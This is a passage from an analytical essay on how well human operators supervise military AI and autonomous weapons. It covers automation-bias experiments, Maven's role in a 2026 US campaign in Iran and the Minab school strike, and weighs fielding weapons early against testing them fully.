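A shorter decision window mainly reduces the time an operator has to understand the situation, and that time shrinks by a larger proportion than the window does. If an operator needs two seconds to notice an alert and two more to stop the machine, a 60-second window leaves 56 seconds to think, a 10-second window leaves six, and a five-second window leaves one.

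People in a hurry also take in less of the available information, and they tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. When a machine gives that first answer, a hurried operator is likely to stay close to it.

In April 2026 ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, proposed that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defences that must act without delay. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven. These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers, and understanding a traffic scene is probably easier than working out whether a radar track is an airliner. ARI also argues that operators with ten seconds or less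 cannot really override a machine, which makes five seconds look too short. It calls five seconds a bare minimum and says operators would also need training and suitable displays.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the overreliance that the Patriot crews showed, can lead people to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. It can occur even without time pressure. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials had plenty of time to question whether hundreds of them had stolen money.

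People can also trust a machine too little. The CSET paper uses the Vincennes as its example, stating that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. According to the official investigation, though, the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves.

### Experiments with a military task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each round. In most of these rounds, an AI or a human analyst suggested an answer after the participant had given one. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their first answer.

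Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have scored 50%, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of haste, because the harder rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible.

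The researchers told some participants that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was "still undergoing testing." When the adviser was an AI, the description changed how often people switched by less than two percentage points. If operators behave the same way, warning them that a system fielded early is unproven will not make them much more careful.

Future officers may take such a warning more seriously. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both.

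The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often than the civilians did, in 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The estimates for only the trials in which it was wrong, adjusted for practice scores and other differences, are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Both groups seemed equally reluctant to accept good advice, failing to follow it in 44% to 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the researchers seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change. They counted 516 trials, close to the total of about 520 expected from 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four out of nine rounds.

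The study is encouraging about military education, but its cadets were volunteers who answered a survey for a little course credit. They had never crewed a missile battery. The civilians took part earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers don't claim to have shown that training caused the difference.

### Experiments with time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of haste better, though with a less military task. In the study, 316 people recruited online chose medicines for imaginary aliens by following written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants worked against a clock.

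| | No clock | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score with AI advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers that people followed | 41% | 59% |
| Time per puzzle with AI advice shown first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |

Time pressure made people much worse at catching the AI's errors, yet those with AI advice still did far better than those without it, so both sides of the argument can cite this experiment. The AI alone would have scored about 70%. People added seven points to that score when they had time and four when they were rushed, so people and AI together did well under pressure mainly because the AI did. If the AI had been worse than anyone knew, rushed people would have been less able to make up for it.

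Other participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Under time pressure they followed 44% of its bad answers instead of 59%, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. A headquarters choosing targets for the next day has time for that, but the delay would use up most of a ship's 17-second decision window.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between working with and without time pressure. Over-reliance rose only from 51% to 56% under time pressure, which may have been chance. But people who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after it was removed. If soldiers do the same, crews drilled to react to missiles in seconds may also rush decisions that could wait.

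Other results are mixed. In a pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an index of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, while participants' confidence in their answers hardly changed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people use AI advice less appropriately and lowered their accuracy. Putting participants' pay at risk made them spend 40% longer on their first decision but didn't make them more accurate. But Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and others in which people with less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the AI less. Time pressure may make people more likely to stick with whichever answer they saw or gave first.

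Experts may do better than online volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts on tasks suited to their work, whereas many of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. This is a good reason not to apply the 59% figure to a missile crew. But the Patriot crews of 2003 were doing their own jobs and had strong reasons to care about the result, and they still trusted the machine. None of these experiments put trained weapon crews under time pressure, so they cannot show what share of errors such a crew would catch.

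### How the Army and the Navy supervised similar machines

The CSET paper compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both can fire without further orders unless someone stops them, and both also let the crew identify aircraft and approve each shot.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. Several qualified sailors helped identify each radar track, and they could do so by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might well be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's training and rules can create automation bias or help prevent it.

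That seems right, since operators of similar machines had very different jobs, but the comparison doesn't show that the Navy's way is safer. The Navy's crew killed 290 people in one incident in 1988, and the Army's crews killed three in two incidents in 2003. Three incidents are too few to compare error rates, and the services faced different threats. The manual also came out three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster rather than how the crew had worked. It told sailors who were short of time to assume that an aircraft without the right IFF reply was an enemy, so a crew that distrusted its equipment could still be quick to fire.

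### People make mistakes too

Supporters of automation can fairly ask how well people do the same work without it. In September 2025 the US Air Force had AI tools and people plan the same kind of complex operation. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48% of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not typically cover such a scenario. The gap is still large, and requiring people to plan without AI could lead to more deaths.

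A tool like this could also improve supervision. It saves about 18 minutes per plan, and a commander could give the staff that time for checking or instead ask for 19 times as many plans. A commander who believes the faster side wins will be tempted to use the saved time to move faster.

In an earlier experiment in the series, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A person reviewing 6,000 solutions in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. After two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as people, although TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more cautious account.

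Even an operator who catches every error stops them one at a time and may not discover the fault that causes them, which testing can help engineers find. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. An operator using that program in war might have rejected three recommendations in ten without learning that most of the bad ones shared a cause.

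### When supervision is a real safeguard

Operators need information that doesn't come from the machine they are checking. In the aircraft experiments, the harder rounds sometimes hid a feature completely, so participants could not tell whether the advice was right. An officer who sees only a target's location and a confidence score is in much the same position.

Operators also need enough time for the number of cases they handle, a control that stops the machine quickly, and commanders who won't punish them for using it. Hawley and colleagues add that the operator's job should make sense as a whole, rather than consist of whatever engineers found too hard to automate. Long practice with expert feedback also helps, because skilled operators regain their grasp of a situation faster after an interruption.

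Operator training depends on testing, though. Hawley and colleagues cite research recommending that operators learn how reliable a machine is, what causes its failures and in which situations they occur. If nobody has established these things, instructors can't teach them or simulate the faults, so operators will be less able to supervise the machine.

Supervision also needs its own test, because designers can be wrong about what people will do. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the aircraft's nose down, and based its safety assessment partly on how it expected pilots to respond if the software acted when it shouldn't. American investigators found that in two crashes and a near-crash in 2018 and 2019, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The crashes killed 346 people. The pilots were trained and could override the software, but Boeing hadn't told them enough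 about it.

A fair test has to count unnecessary interventions as well as missed errors, because an operator who vetoes everything catches every mistake but makes the weapon useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both. In the example of 10,000 cases, the machine is right 9,990 times. An operator who catches nine of its ten errors but also blocks 1% of its correct decisions will block about 100 correct decisions. Blocking that many may be acceptable when choosing buildings to bomb, but not when shooting at incoming missiles.

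Testers who plant errors to measure a crew's catch rate have to decide how often to plant them. Planting 30 errors at a natural rate of one in 1,000 takes 30,000 cases, or 300 days at 100 cases a day. Planting one in every ten cases takes three days, but a crew that meets ten errors a day will probably stay more alert than a crew that meets one every ten days. Testers can partly get around this by hiding a few errors in long, dull simulator shifts. They should treat the catch rate from a short test full of planted errors as close to the best the crew will manage.

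## Drones and AI targeting tested through use in war

Faults that get past both the tests and the crew appear in use. Some developers plan for this by fielding a system early, watching what goes wrong and sending out corrections, as companies do with phone apps. Kreps lists such wartime updates as one of four ways armed forces now adopt AI. The others are official programmes, trials during exercises, and "shadow" use, in which units use unapproved commercial tools.

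### How a force learns from use

Use in war produces data that no test range can, because the jammers are real and the enemy chooses the conditions. To learn from this data, someone has to record what the system did, recognise a failure, and report it to a person who can fix it and get the fix back to the units. How much a force learns depends mostly on whether anyone recognises the failures.

Suppose a force uses a system N times a day, a fault causes a failure in a fraction p of those uses, and people recognise a fraction d of the failures. Then, on average,

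days until the first report = 1 ÷ (N × p × d)

failures before the fix = 1 ÷ d + N × p × days needed for the fix

The term 1 ÷ d is the number of failures it takes for someone to recognise one. It does not depend on p, so a rare fault does no more damage before its discovery than a common one that is equally easy to see, although the force takes longer to discover it. The table compares two invented faults.

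| | A drone loses sight of its target | A target list contains a civilian building |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a day | 100 | 300 |
| Failures | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share that people recognise | 9 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Average wait for the first report | about half an hour | 67 days |
| Time to fix | 7 days | 60 days |
| Failures before the fix | about 350 | about 38 |

The first fault costs about $175,000 at $500 per drone, which is cheap for a weapons test. The second fault causes far fewer failures, but each one may kill a family.

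I set the share of recognised failures low in the second column for a reason.

A pilot sees immediately when a drone misses a tank, but a headquarters may record a strike on the wrong house as a success.

In 2019, American forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Even an honest record of the software's accuracy might count the incident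 as a success, because the software correctly detected a vehicle.

Kreps wants every AI recommendation to be recorded with the time, the model version, the threshold used and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. Without such records, a force can learn the wrong lesson from experience, as the US Army did from Patriot's apparent success in 1991.

### Ukraine's guided drones

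Ukrainian pilots fly many of their attack drones by watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails in the last seconds of flight, either because Russian forces jam it or because the drone descends behind terrain that blocks the signal. Terminal guidance partly solves this problem by letting the pilot mark a target on the screen, after which image-tracking software steers the drone the rest of the way. Because the pilot still selects the target, the Pentagon would call such a drone semi-autonomous.

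Developers added this software mainly to defeat jamming. The pilot takes as long as before to decide, so a doctrine of fast decision does little to explain why they added it.

The best-known figures are field estimates from a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She put the success rate of manually flown drones at 10% to 20% and that of drones with autonomous guidance at 70% to 80%. At those rates, a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Units may have given the drones with autonomous guidance to better pilots or sent them after easier targets, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large improvement.

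Learning from use suits this problem well. Suppose a unit flies 20 drones with new software and counts at least nine hits as an improvement. A version that hits 70% of the time will reach that mark more than 99% of the time, while one that hits 20% of the time will reach it only about 1% of the time. A busy unit could get this result in a day. A fix can come almost as fast. Kreps writes that updates to Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, arrived in days rather than months.

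The same 20 flights would show almost nothing about how often the software switches from a tank to a passing car. Image trackers can lose a target that passes behind trees or smoke, and sometimes lock onto something else. Terminal guidance matters most after the radio link has failed and the pilot has lost the video feed, so unless another drone is watching, nobody may know what the first one hit.

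Under a Ukrainian government scheme, units submit video of their strikes and, once officials have checked it, earn points to spend on more equipment. This gives developers and commanders a lot of footage of hits, but crews have much less reason to submit footage of drones that fail to hit a target.

Use in war exposed some poor equipment. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones the year before because the drones crashed and missed their targets. Soldiers could see those failures, but a less visible fault in Telegram and WhatsApp lasted longer. Ukrainian troops had adopted the apps to coordinate, and the apps seemed to work because messages got through. But they leaked data about who was communicating, which Russia could exploit. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices only in September 2024, about two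 and a half years after the full-scale invasion began.

American-style independent operational testing seems to have played little part in fielding these drones. Developers tried them on ranges and then with units. Ukrainian commanders also use AI to speed up decisions. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told American lawmakers in September 2026 that AI had cut some decisions from hours to minutes (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Video of a drone strike is poor evidence for judging those uses, because it may show whether the drone hit the vehicle but not whether the vehicle belonged on the target list.

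### Replicator and its successors

The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years. The stated reason was to keep pace with China (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks complained that American military innovation was moving too slowly towards systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many." This argument is about numbers and delivery times, so it would apply to slow drones as well as fast ones.

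Officials knew that some of the technology was immature. Bajak wrote that the programme would force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, and that many of the Pentagon's more than 800 unclassified AI projects were still in testing. A spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under the formal review that Pentagon policy required.

Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by August 2025 instead of the thousands planned, according to press reports. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the systems had proved unreliable, too expensive or too slow to build. The work passed to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

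Drone boats have failed in several tests. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one stalled during a Navy test off California, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. In a test weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters's sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. In another trial, in May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software stopped responding to commands, according to The Wall Street Journal.

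Anduril answered that it tests constantly and fails often because that is how it improves its products. This is a fair defence of failures in trials, since engineers can learn from a boat that stalls off California and nobody was relying on it in combat. The defence would be weaker if the Navy bought boats faster than engineers could fix them, and it was already buying some in quantity.

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a military command for autonomous weapons, on 30 September 2026, and it is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange." The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary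 could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act in time.

Officials again emphasise fast production and low cost more than fast decisions in battle. The milestones that Vincent lists cover careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. None concerns testing, but the headquarters does not exist yet and so has little to test. Hegseth named the project behind it after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where, he said, the English won with "a new technology — the longbow." The English had already beaten the French with longbows at Crécy 69 years earlier, so by Agincourt the weapon had a long record of use in war.

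### Israel's target lists

Speed is much closer to the stated purpose of AI targeting. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 a day during the fighting there in 2021. Kochavi considered this a success, since an air force that runs out of targets has to slow down.

Israel tested Lavender, its software for identifying suspected militants, according to an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its identifications and found about 90% correct. The army then approved the system for wide use. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

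If Abraham is right, the test was reasonable, and the problem was what commanders did with the result. A sample of several hundred is large enough to measure a 10% error rate fairly well. Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, so at that rate about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked. The test measured only the software's errors, not how many of them an officer would catch in 20 seconds.

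Use in war is unlikely to correct such a system's mistakes, because it is hard to establish after a strike that a person killed was not a militant. Kreps notes that public reporting does not even make clear what data is used by Gospel, Israel's system for proposing buildings as targets.

### Maven in Operation Epic Fury

Project Maven began as a way to handle more drone video than analysts could watch. Kreps writes that its object-detection software went from training to live operations in less than a year. By December 2017 American forces were using it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, according to Manson's book. Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where reported harm rose after its introduction. But the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the software may not have caused the rise.

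Maven later grew into the Maven Smart System, which was built by the company Palantir and combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tried it in a long series of exercises. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps's soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. The software has presumably improved since then. In a 2024 study, Emelia Probasco of CSET credited the system with letting about 20 people do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

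Maven had been tested in exercises for years before it was used in war. The published results include much about its speed and some about how well it recognises tanks. They do not include an error rate for whole target lists, which is the figure that matters most to people living near a target.

Maven's largest trial came on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used the AI model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Manson's book describes a later capacity of 5,000 targets a day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story in which five people familiar with the matter said Israel was using Maven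 too.

One thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 is one every 17 seconds. Many people can work at once, so an officer could have had longer than that to review each target. If a proper review took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need about 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would need more than 300. A large headquarters could find 63 people, but whether it did so is not public.

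Pentagon officials say that commanders make every decision to strike. But Mysyshyn told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," because the person pressing it may lack the time or information to disagree.

A short list of known errors is weak evidence of a low error rate, even if Maven's defenders can point to 13,000 strikes and few known disasters. The invented target list in the table, with 300 strikes a day and one wrong building in 1,000, would produce about 11 wrong strikes in 38 days. If people recognised only one in 20 of these, the chance that they would recognise none during the campaign is about 57%.

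### The strike on the school in Minab

People did recognise one error. In the opening hour of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, while children were in class. Investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

The missile was a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault and that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation by 12 March. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Pentagon had still not officially accepted responsibility by late September.

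Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which officials wanted to examine further. The Pentagon also delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The Pentagon has not published the findings or the review.

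Outside investigators had to work without the American records. In March, Amnesty International concluded that the missile had struck the school building directly and that the United States had failed to take precautions to protect civilians (Common Dreams, *Amnesty Says US Must Be Held to Account for Bombing Iran School*, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. On 17 September it reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) adds that the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd on the same day as the school strike.

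Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the school building was the intended target and ruled out a stray hit during an attack on the military site next door. An officer may have targeted the building believing that it belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, so the finding does not show that anyone meant to kill children.

Mysyshyn testified at a hearing held the day before the UN report came out. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the official notice, describes the hearing's subject as military AI and human rights in general. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none spoke for the Pentagon. The hearing was not an inquiry into the Minab strike, and its witnesses could not establish what had caused it.

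The evidence is strongest for old data as a cause. Within about a week, officials told reporters that outdated intelligence was at least partly to blame. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, says American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility when it was operating as a school. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed this, but none of the competing accounts contradicts it.

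Three people told CNN that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*). The targets went onto the strike list anyway. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's target-development software, and that the sources said officers ignored them for "expediency." This remains an allegation by anonymous sources.

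If the claim is true, the United States set the deadline itself by choosing the day the war began. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 buildings would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 analysts. But "expediency" could mean, for example, a fixed date for the attack, a shortage of staff or impatience, so it is not evidence that anyone skipped the check to follow a doctrine of fast decision.

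It has not been established whether AI caused the error behind the school strike in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame. It also reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest, a narrower role than the one Kane and Chaudhry describe. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others told Semafor that people had overlooked clear signs of a school. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

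Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all the American strikes. It may well have supported this one, but that would not make it the cause. Good software can pass on a false record unchanged, and can make it more dangerous by moving it from a database to a strike list before anyone with local knowledge has seen it. If CNN's sources are right, the software carried a warning that people overrode.

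Cuts to the staff who protect civilians are another possible explanation. In 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme would almost certainly have reduced such harm. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. In an eight-hour day, ten people dividing 1,000 targets between them could spend almost five minutes on each, while one person reviewing them all could spend only 29 seconds on each.

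After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Officers have added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets. These sensible changes show that a force can learn from use even when the error is rare. But testers could have prompted them before the war by planting a few outdated records in the database and checking whether anyone caught them.

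The fix also depended on publicity. The dead were schoolchildren, the missile was identifiable, and reporters and UN investigators pursued the case for months. If an outdated record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, or on a house whose owners nobody interviewed, probably nothing would have changed. Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. The Pentagon has no such rule. Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases by itself, so a person has to notice each false entry and change it.

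## When fielding before full testing is justified

The changes to Maven after the Minab strike came too late to protect the children in the school. But testing can also lead to deaths when it delays a useful system that troops need to survive. A commander who always insists on full testing will sometimes lose more people than one who fields a system before testing is complete.

### The case for fielding early

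If a new jammer would save two soldiers a month, delaying it six months for testing would mean 12 deaths it could have prevented. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody will record the test schedule as their cause.

The best-known American example is the MRAP, or mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle, a heavy truck whose V-shaped hull deflects blasts from below. Marine commanders in western Iraq asked for 1,169 of them in February 2005, when roadside bombs were killing troops in much lighter vehicles. The request stalled at headquarters. In April 2007 a Marine general said that attackers had struck the MRAPs already in western Iraq more than 300 times without killing a Marine inside. By the statistical rule of three, that is good evidence that fewer than about one attack in 100 would kill a Marine inside. The next month Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's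 top purchasing priority, and the Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 for more than $40 billion.

The Pentagon chose MRAP designs based on proven technology, tested early vehicles while factories built more, and cancelled an order for 100 from one maker after poor results. Some faults still reached the troops. The vehicles were top-heavy, and nearly 40 of 66 accidents over about seven months in 2007 and 2008 involved rollovers.

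Officials credited the MRAP with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan doubted this because they found no clear fall in deaths when Army units replaced moderately armoured vehicles with MRAPs. Testing did not cause most of the Marines' long wait for MRAPs. The MRAP is also an imperfect precedent for autonomous weapons, because a faulty truck mainly endangers the people inside it.

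A second argument for fielding early is that the enemy keeps changing. Suppose a jammer works against the enemy's current drones, but the enemy will switch to new radios in eight months whether or not the jammer is fielded. A six-month test would leave the jammer two months of useful life. The argument is weaker if the enemy changes radios only in response to the jammer, since testing then delays the jammer's useful life without shortening it.

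Some faults also appear only in use, however long the tests last. Ukraine has gone furthest in accepting this. It used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and now takes as little as two weeks, according to Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it." The United States has moved quickly too with LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. A small company won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

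Steckler also gives examples of haste that went badly. Marines in Vietnam had to rely on the M-16, a rifle that was fielded rapidly and failed often, and in the early 2000s the Army issued untested body armour. The Switchblade, an attack drone costing roughly $100,000, struggled against Russian jamming because its early tests had been too limited. The soldier's answer works for a $500 drone when there are others to use instead, but soldiers can't stop using their only rifle in the middle of a battle.

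### Comparing the expected losses

A commander can set the two kinds of loss side by side. Fielding now saves more lives if

lives saved per month × months of delay > chance of a serious defect × chance that testing finds it × deaths it would cause

The left side is the harm caused by waiting, and the right side is the benefit of testing. The right side includes the chance that testing finds the defect, because a test that misses it prevents no deaths.

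Suppose a system would save 2 lives a month and testing would take 6 months, so waiting would mean 12 more deaths. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a defect that would kill 100 people, and that testing would find it 70% of the time. The test then saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14 lives on average, and the commander should test first. If the chance of a defect is only 10%, the test saves 7 lives on average, and the commander should field the system now.

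The break-even point is 12 ÷ (0.7 × 100), or about 17%. Few officials could say confidently whether a new weapon's chance of a serious defect is above or below that.

This comparison counts every life equally. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill a bystander than to fail to save a soldier would give the right side more weight. The comparison also treats the decision as all or nothing, although a force can run a shorter test or field a system for only some tasks.

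### How a belief in speed tilts the estimate

All five numbers are guesses, and anyone who believes in fast decisions has a reason to skew each one slightly. The changes in this table are small and invented.

| Estimate | Neutral | Shaded | A believer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per month | 2 | 2.5 | Faster decisions must save lives |
| Months of delay | 6 | 8 | Tests always overrun |
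| Chance of a serious defect | 20% | 15% | The demonstrations went well |
| Chance that testing finds it | 70% | 60% | War is the only real test |
| Deaths it would cause | 100 | 80 | Crews will stop most errors |

With the neutral figures, the comparison is 12 lives against 14 and favours testing. With the shaded ones it is 20 against about 7, so fielding looks nearly three times better. No single estimate is outrageous, and an honest official could defend each of them in a meeting. (A cautious tester could shade all five the other way and never approve anything.)

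The chance of a defect is the hardest number to check, because testing is the main way to learn it. An official deciding whether to skip a test has to estimate what the test would show. Demonstrations are of little help, since the manufacturer usually chooses the conditions.

When full test results are missing, the best substitute is the record of similar systems. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* covers 75 operational tests in fiscal 2015. Problems serious enough to hurt the tester's verdict on the system appeared in 48 of them, and 29 (39%) revealed serious problems that nobody had known about, even though most of these systems had already been through developmental testing. Many of the problems would not have killed anyone, and some were poor manuals or unreliable parts. Still, anyone who puts the chance of a serious surprise at 5% should have to explain why the system in question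 is so much better than the usual one.

A known fault can seem harmless until crews use the system in an operational test. Contractor tests of the Ship Self-Defense System, which helps Navy ships stop incoming missiles, had found problems, but fixing them was a low priority. The operational test then showed that these problems could cause the ship to miss cruise missiles.

### War, peace and the fear of falling behind

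In peacetime, delaying a weapon does almost no immediate harm because nobody is dying for lack of it. The case for haste therefore rests on the chance that war will begin before testing ends. Fielding the weapon untested creates a longer risk, because a hidden defect may remain until a war years later.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of war during a six-month test and a 20% chance during the system's later years of service. Suppose also that fighting without the system, or with a defective one, would cause 400 additional deaths. Waiting for the test then causes 0.02 × 400 = 8 deaths on average. Using the earlier 20% and 70%, testing prevents 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 400, or about 11. A force at peace should therefore usually test, unless it has good reason to expect war within months or exercises would reveal the defect anyway.

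Steckler fairly objects that a force needs time to absorb new weapons. Ukrainian pilots began training on the F-16 soon after the United States agreed to the jets' transfer in May 2023. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and it took several more months to fly them consistently. This is a reason to give units early copies to train with, which a force can do before it clears the weapon for combat.

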